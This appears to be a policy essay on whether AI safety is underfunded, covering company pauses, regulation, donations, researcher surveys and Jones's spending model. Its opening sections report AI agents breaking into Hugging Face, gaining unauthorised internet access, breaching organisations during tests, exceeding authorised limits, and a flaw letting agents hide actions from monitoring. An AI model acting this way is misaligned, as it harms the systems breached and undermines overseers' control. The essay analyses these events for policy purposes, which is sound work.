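In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also tightened security, which caused significant costs and delays to its research, and expanded its monitoring of models, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity.

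In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic suspended external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

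This is good evidence for the incentive view. In a close race, companies gave up weeks of work and held back a product they could have sold. Their own staff did most of the necessary repairs, and the companies paid for them.

But OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong, as we would expect if accidents were what made the company careful. Reacting this way is reasonable when everyone survives the accident, but it can't help with one that nobody recovers from. An optimist can reply that small accidents will come first and companies will learn from them how to avoid large ones. This works only if companies notice the small accidents and those accidents resemble the large ones.

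OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups said they had not verified the fixes.

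Anthropic had similar failures. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

The companies' written policies also suggest that their caution has limits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the dangers of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI made a related change in 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements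 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025). It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

Those are real conditions, and Anthropic did suspend some of its work six months after dropping its pledge. Still, both policies let a company's caution depend on what its competitors do, as in Gan's model and the race experiment. A company's willingness to pause for 11 days is also weak evidence that it would accept the years of delay under Gan's common rule, especially if it had to do so alone.

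### What governments add

A government has much better reasons than a company to pay for safety, because a catastrophe would harm its citizens. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If Americans bore a quarter of the $100 trillion loss in the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would give them an expected loss of $250 billion. A US government that cared only about Americans should still buy the $50 billion programme, since it would save them five times its cost. If governments do too little, the more likely reasons are that they don't know how large the risk is, can't act quickly, or fear that another country will get ahead.

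The European Union has gone furthest in legislating AI safety. Its AI Act sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion. That is enough to make it write reports and run tests that cost a few million dollars, but not enough to make it pay for a $50 billion programme that is worth only $14 billion to its shareholders. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost it much more.

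American states have begun by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, concluded in February 2026 that it was too early to tell how the new requirements in Europe, California and South Korea would affect the risks.

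The US federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. Its four-point plan focuses on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

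The accord has no penalties, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

Gan raises a different objection, which applies even if every company keeps its word. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so each still gains as much as before from speeding up. In his model, forcing every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the common rule on research lowers it to 4.1 percent. These figures are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, but they show how a company could pass an audit while still developing AI dangerously fast.

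Governments could also treat AI developers like operators of nuclear power stations, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes. Developers would be liable for certain disasters whether or not they were at fault, up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to buy insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to charge careless companies more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also supports compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, partly because many companies are likely to worry more about falling behind competitors than about rare and uncertain liabilities. Insurance would narrow the gap in the example but not close it, because no insurer could pay out $100 trillion.

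All of these policies require officials who understand the technology. Policymakers have little access to information about how companies test their models. Government institutes have also found it hard to keep their staff, as Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

### Does donated money add to their effort or replace it?

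Donations can displace company and government money as well as money from other donors. Suppose a donor gives $10 million for research on making AI models follow instructions more reliably, and there is a 90 percent chance that an AI company would have funded it anyway. On average, the gift adds only $1 million of new research and saves the company $9 million, which it can spend on anything, including developing more powerful models. Displacement is less of a worry in global health, where the other funder usually spends the money it saves on another health programme.

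If the donor instead pays for a public investigation of the company's safety failures, the chance that the company would have funded it might be 10 percent. The same $10 million then produces, on average, $9 million of new work. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that donors shouldn't discount the whole field by the same amount for work that companies would have funded anyway. Research that helps sell a product is the easiest to leave to companies.

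Donations can also pay for expertise that companies and governments later rely on. Coefficient Giving made a large grant to Redwood in November 2025. Eight months later, after the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse it. Berger told Smith that organisations like this "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that regulators might later hire their staff. Berger is not neutral, since his organisation funded Redwood. But the timing supports his claim, because neither OpenAI nor a government could have created an experienced team in the days after the breach.

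Donors have reason to fund groups that examine OpenAI, even though the company could easily pay for this itself, because an examiner who needs its next contract has a motive to go easy on it. Under the White House accord, the companies will hire their own auditors. METR and Redwood were able to state publicly that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Zuckerberg himself has called for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators", according to Mathur. A government could also fund evaluators, either directly or through a levy on all the companies, and donors would then have less reason to do so.

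Donations can't make outside safety groups fully independent of AI companies. These groups can examine a company's private models only if the company lets them or a law forces it to. Some of the largest donors may also have much of their wealth in AI companies. A group can reduce its dependence on those donors by raising money from several sources, but that doesn't give it access to the models.

Independent donations matter most for work that might hurt the companies or embarrass the government. AI companies do fund lobbying, as Anthropic did with its gift to Public First Action, but a company is unlikely to fund a campaign for a rule that would cost it more than it cost its rivals. A government is unlikely to pay critics to argue that its voluntary accord is too weak. If Gan is right that a common rule would do far more than one company's restraint, this work could be very valuable, and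 much of the money for it will have to come from donors with no stake in who wins the AI race.

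## Is the risk large enough to deserve more priority?

Donors have no reason to fill the gaps left by companies and governments unless the danger is large enough to be worth reducing. Many researchers doubt that it is. Some expect society to have decades to adjust, and others expect today's methods to stall. Still others accept that AI is dangerous but think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer. These views don't depend on each other, and the events of 2026 weakened the case for some much more than for others.

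### Will society have time to adjust?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Before a bank can make much use of a new model, someone has to build a product around it, the staff have to change how they work, and the bank has to satisfy its regulators. They also call the idea of superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan summed up how prepared society is for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

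If *AI as Normal Technology* is right that change will be gradual, people will have time to notice problems and fix them, and there is less reason to spend heavily in advance. One critic, the blogger oliviahelens, writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, though she expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

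But criminals can adopt AI without retraining staff or consulting a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They explain that their argument about slow adoption concerned jobs, and that the danger of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They think AI could upset that balance in cybersecurity, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

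Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. Governments could instead try to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, as they do with nuclear weapons, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to fail because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a physical ingredient that is hard to get. Rivals can match the best models within months, and some developers publish models that anyone can download. A government that wanted to delay the spread for longer would have to require licenses for models and restrict what researchers could share, and it would face the same demand for restrictions with the next technology.

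The essay supports this with the history of software security. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone, including attackers, could download them. Defenders used them too, and had better access to the systems they were protecting. The essay acknowledges that such changes can be painful, as when 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops. For biological weapons, it recommends checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

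Derek Thompson, the journalist whose essay they were answering, objects that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, so earlier technologies are a poor guide. Resilience also works less well against an engineered pandemic than against cyberattacks. Software companies learned to defend themselves by surviving thousands of attacks, but the first failure to stop an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

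The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against part of the "normal technology" view. OpenAI's agents did the damage during development, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that Hugging Face survived and that OpenAI repaired its systems, as they would expect of a resilient society. The incident isn't evidence against their claims about jobs.

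Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about everything, AI safety may still get too little money. They describe governments' efforts on resilience as "underwhelming" and say resilience needs significant investment. They add that the US government has yet to take concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They mostly object to how people want to divide the effort. A donor who agreed with them would give nothing to a campaign for licensing AI models, but might pay for DNA screening, hospital security or independent audits.

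### Will AI improve itself very quickly?

Some of the most alarming scenarios involve AI systems that design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until they far surpass people within a few years. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such scenarios depend on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. For example, chip makers need about 18 times as many researchers to double chip density as they did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that one slow step can delay a research programme, that computing needs energy and materials, and that large increases in computing power have often brought modest gains in performance. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

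AI progress could still run away even if new ideas get harder to find, depending on how much harder they get. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, the first doubling of their ability takes a year, and each doubling makes them twice as fast at research. If each doubling also needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and ten doublings take under four years, leaving the systems about a thousand times as capable. If each doubling needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and ten take 113 years. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's point that they do doesn't rule out a runaway on its own. Nobody has reliably measured how much more research each doubling needs.

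AI researchers are divided on how likely AI is to speed up its own development. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about the argument that automating AI research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2 percent said that AI systems that can improve themselves with little human help already exist, and another 21.4 percent expected them within two years. These opinions about what AI can do are weak evidence of how quickly a self-improving system would run out of easy gains.

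Thorstad's argument is a reason to worry less about a sudden takeover by a system far beyond human ability. It is a much weaker reason to worry less about misuse, because a model can help someone make a pathogen without redesigning itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also did so without an intelligence explosion.

### Have language models nearly reached their limit?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mostly by predicting text, and he thinks they lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. If he is right, the most dangerous systems would require an invention that nobody has made yet.

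Many researchers agree with at least part of this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 percent of 475 surveyed members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 percent said artificial general intelligence would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3 percent said it already existed.

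AI's recent progress in mathematics weakens the sceptics' case. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a Le Monde article on the results, with a headline that includes the words "They have annihilated my field of research". OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checkable proofs could contain errors, and the number of manuscripts doesn't show how many of the theorems are important. Still, the 22-year forecast now looks far too long, and it is hard to argue that current methods can't produce original reasoning.

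Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject for AI, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Checking whether a robot has wired a house properly is harder, and the same researchers expected it to be 17 years before AI could do that job. LeCun could be right that AI systems don't understand the physical world, but still underestimate what they can do without that understanding. An attack on a hospital's computers, for example, could do serious harm without requiring any physical skill.

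### Is the risk unknowable, or a distraction?

Another objection is that nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk. Grace and colleagues report that when Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the chance of an AI catastrophe in different ways, the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. People gave much lower estimates if they first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers know more about the subject, but they also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

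This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, including reassuringly low ones. If an inspector can't tell whether a bridge is sound, the council should probably pay for a better inspection. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. A donor who thinks the risk is unknowable therefore has a reason to favour testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and investigating accidents over projects that make sense only if catastrophe is likely.

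O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London argue that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of harms that are more immediate and fall unequally on different people. They want policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. In their survey, researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms of AI from a list: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

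Even if this is true, showing that catastrophic risk is a distraction would require evidence that work on one kind of harm reduces work on the other. That could happen if a minister had time for only one AI bill, but an audit that reveals a company's poor security helps against both fraud and loss of control. The division between present and future harms has also become less clear. Before 2026, people could dismiss as speculation the idea of an AI system breaking into another company's computers without instructions from anyone.

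The more practical form of the objection is that $1 million may do more good against deepfakes than against catastrophe, which no capability test can refute. A donor who thinks so would be giving to a different cause, which she should compare with AI safety as she would compare global health. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism is no reason to oppose laws on present harms.

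### Researchers want more safety research

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it does. The respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals, so most of them do not work on safety. They chose from "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" and "much more".

| Survey | Fieldwork | Number of respondents | "More" or "much more" |
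|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first wave | 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 in the whole survey | 68% |
| AI Impacts, second wave | 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| AI Impacts, third wave | 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |
| AI Impacts, fourth wave | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | 72% |

The figures for the first three waves come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives all the answers for 2016: 5 percent said much less, 6 percent less, 41 percent about the same, 35 percent more and 12 percent much more. The last two add up to 47 percent, slightly below the 49 percent in the 2025 paper. By 2023, the share answering much less, less or about the same had fallen to 30 percent.

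Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar but shorter question and warned that different definitions of safety might explain some of the rise since 2016. AI Impacts' broad definition covers any AI-related research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities, such as making models easier to interpret or studying how policy could maximise AI's public benefits. Someone who cares only about biased hiring software could therefore answer "much more". In 2023 half the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, which made no significant difference to their answers.

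The fourth wave came out in September 2026, almost two years after its fieldwork. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10 percent, compared with 5 percent a year earlier. Researchers' views changed much less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few change their minds. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents to this question answered at least 10 percent. In 2024 the share was 51 percent across three versions of the question, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

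Respondents who wanted more safety research didn't necessarily want slower AI progress. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent of respondents in the fourth wave chose faster than now, 29 percent chose the current speed and 34 percent chose slower.

Researchers were also less enthusiastic about alignment when they were asked to compare it with other work. In 2023, 54 percent called the problem that advanced AI might give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" very important or among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The value of working on it today is closer to what a donor needs to know, because it depends on what extra effort would achieve now.

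### Why only 3 percent name existential risk

The UCL survey seems to suggest the opposite. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4 percent named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent).

The two surveys are compatible because people usually have several worries, and naming one as the greatest doesn't mean they are unconcerned about the others. For example, 100 homeowners might all want a better fire brigade, but when asked what worries them most about their homes, 60 might say the mortgage, 37 the damp and only 3 a fire.

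AI Impacts' own results show the same pattern. In the fourth wave, 83 percent of respondents thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 43 to 46 percent said the same of scenarios in which powerful AI has badly set goals. Many must have worried about both.

The 3 percent figure for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Another 4.0 percent wrote about alignment and control, 2.0 percent about advanced AI, 1.6 percent about safety in general and 1.0 percent about disempowerment. If no answer fell into more than one group, the five groups add up to 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use. This total overstates concern about catastrophe, since some of these answers had nothing to do with it. But Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*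 that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story". Malicious use is also partly a safety matter, because it includes attacks that could kill many people as well as ordinary scams.

The samples differ too. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues and, in 2023, paid them $50. UCL paid nothing and invited people who had posted papers online in four areas of computer science, including some who only applied AI in other fields or studied its effects. About 15 percent of those invited answered AI Impacts in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, while 7.6 percent answered UCL. With so few replies, either survey could be inaccurate if people with strong views were more likely to respond.

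O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters in its survey and for asking them directly about extinction, and note that the group focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the same survey and describes headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out that the extinction questions also covered permanent disempowerment.

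Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply, and the team looked for a large bias and found no sign of one. This answers the charge that worried researchers were more likely to respond. But it doesn't show that the respondents are good forecasters, and their answers give reason for doubt. In the fourth wave, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

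Neither survey is very informative about people inside the leading AI companies. The fourth AI Impacts wave probably had too few of them, because its sample came from venues where these companies now publish less.

### Insiders and the public

Some insiders became much more outspoken in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, said he personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control very soon.

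These people know the newest systems better than most survey respondents do, but they are a poor sample. Alignment research attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, and journalists have more reason to report a frightening estimate than a calm one. Irving is also about to lead the organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Polls of the safety community have the same weakness. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them memos by leading figures to read before polling them.

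The Cybernews poll is newer than the large academic surveys and includes people outside the safety community. In it, 30.4 percent found it very plausible, and 33.3 percent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is well above the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' fourth wave, but the questions differ, and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people could be off by about ten percentage points.

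The American public also sees a large risk. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults on behalf of Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In an earlier YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulating AI, 70 percent of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a survey in which only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

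People give up nothing by answering this way. Agreeing that something should be a global priority doesn't commit them to higher taxes, and the statement doesn't mention what would get less money instead. It may also be sensible for people who expect AI to destroy humanity to keep using chatbots, though SmarterArticles finds this strange. One person who stops using them won't make humanity any safer, just as one person who stops flying won't halt climate change.

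### What opinions can show about spending

The surveys show that concern about AI extends beyond safety groups that need donations. Most of the researchers in the later AI Impacts waves wanted more safety research, and about half put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. They may be mistaken, but sceptics can no longer claim that all serious researchers dismiss the risk.

These answers are much harder to turn into a budget. A researcher who would add $1 million and one who would add $100 billion both answer "more". The question gives no figure for what society already spends, and many researchers probably don't know it. Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, but the share of researchers who wanted more priority barely changed. They may have come to think more spending was needed as AI improved. They may also have been expressing general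 sympathy for safety, and would answer "more" after almost any increase.

The last wave was in December 2024, before the much larger increases of 2025 and 2026, so respondents couldn't say whether the present total is enough. They also weren't experts on whether a particular nonprofit could use another grant well.

Estimates of the risk are more useful for setting a budget, but they vary widely. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38 percent, while AI experts' median was 3 percent, according to Grace and colleagues. The 10 percent in AI Impacts' fourth wave is 26 times the superforecasters' figure, but it also covers disempowerment and has no deadline.

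Even a 0.38 percent risk may justify a great deal of spending. In the earlier example, the $50 billion safety programme was worth its cost to society if the chance of disaster was above 0.05 percent, and the superforecasters' estimate is more than seven times that. A sceptic who accepts their estimate but thinks society already spends enough would do better to question whether another $50 billion would remove much of the risk, which none of these surveys covered.

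## How much should a society spend to reduce the risk?

To turn a probability of catastrophe into a budget, a society also needs to know how much it values the lives at stake and how much of the risk its money would remove. Governments already put a value on lives when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same method to AI. He concludes that in most of the cases he considers, the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of its GDP on the problem every year, even if nobody cared about future generations.

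### The rough calculation

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. This figure comes mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous work, and isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they receive $10 million for one expected death.

At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual US GDP of about $85,000 per person. The amount can exceed a year's GDP because it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and the country produces its GDP again every year. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Americans could spread the payment over that time, at about 5 percent of GDP a year. Both figures are the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole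 risk. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

Jones also compares AI with Covid. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts put the danger from AI at least that high. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 percent.

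### The model

Jones treats society as one average person with an income to divide between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If the person survives, the rest of life follows. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is wellbeing from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is wellbeing over the rest of life, and β slightly discounts V because it comes later. Spending more on safety lowers u(c) but makes the person more likely to live to enjoy V.

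At the best level of spending, the last dollar for safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rewrites this condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 per year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With figures Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, or 1.8 percent.

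For a fuller answer, he has to specify how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that money can remove. N is the number of people, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. To choose α, Jones asks how much of the removable risk would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on it, and his baseline answer is half. He also assumes that the risk starts at 1 percent and that money can remove at most half of it, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent.

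With these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the optimal share changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Baseline | Lower value, and best share of GDP | Higher value, and best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
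| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m: 8.3% | $15m: 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |
| Future people who count | none | – | as many as are alive now: 29.5% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP removed 80 percent of the removable risk, society would remove most of that risk sooner and should spend less than in the baseline. With a longer horizon, it can also spend less each year because it can spread the spending over more years.

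The best budget in the model is sometimes zero. As a rough rule, this happens when the product of three numbers is less than one: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes, the number of years, and the value of removing all of that risk as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the baseline they are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so the product is 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. It would also be zero if money could remove only 10 percent of the risk instead of 50, or if the risk were 0.1 percent to begin with. The best budget rises steeply once the product passes one, so few combinations of assumptions give a small but positive budget.

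Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The average recommended spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65.1 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent. A New York Times article, reprinted as DT Next's *Future-proofing*, overstated the first result by reporting that at least 1 percent was justified in "almost every scenario". Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the average to 18.4 percent of GDP, and allowing the risk to be as high as 10 percent raises it to 20.7 percent.

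### Why these figures look too high

The model's results conflict with Jones's own rough calculation. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, so it doesn't justify spending $85,000. Yet under the model, society should spend more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade.

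The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. When Jones calculates how much safety the spending buys, he uses ten years of income, so 15.8 percent of it is 1.58 years of GDP. But he values the rest of life at 180 times one year's consumption, which would be 18 in ten-year units. The model therefore compares the benefit of ten years of spending with roughly one year of its cost.

Using the same units for both has the same effect on the baseline as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget for a 1 percent risk is then zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. The 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones gives for a 0.5 percent risk becomes the best budget for a 5 percent risk, and his 15.8 percent becomes the best budget for a 10 percent risk. The budget falls to zero in every other case in the table except the one that counts future people, where it falls to about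 5 percent of GDP. The averages from the simulations would fall too. Jones repeated the 8 percent average in slides in August 2025, and Gilson (2026) reported it in an interview with him for Stanford's business school.

The corrected model still supports enormous budgets for people who think the risk is 5 or 10 percent. For those who accept the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, it supports no spending unless money reduces the risk much more effectively than Jones assumes. His assumption is very pessimistic, because it implies that reducing the risk by even the first 0.1 percentage point would cost about $9 trillion.

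### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that the United States could buy at least that much safety for less than $400 billion. They start from a list of projects to reduce the danger from pandemics, nuclear war and AI over ten years, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to monitor waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within the decade.

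Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points, because such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, near the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, as if the government paid the whole cost at the start and got the whole benefit at the end. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost.

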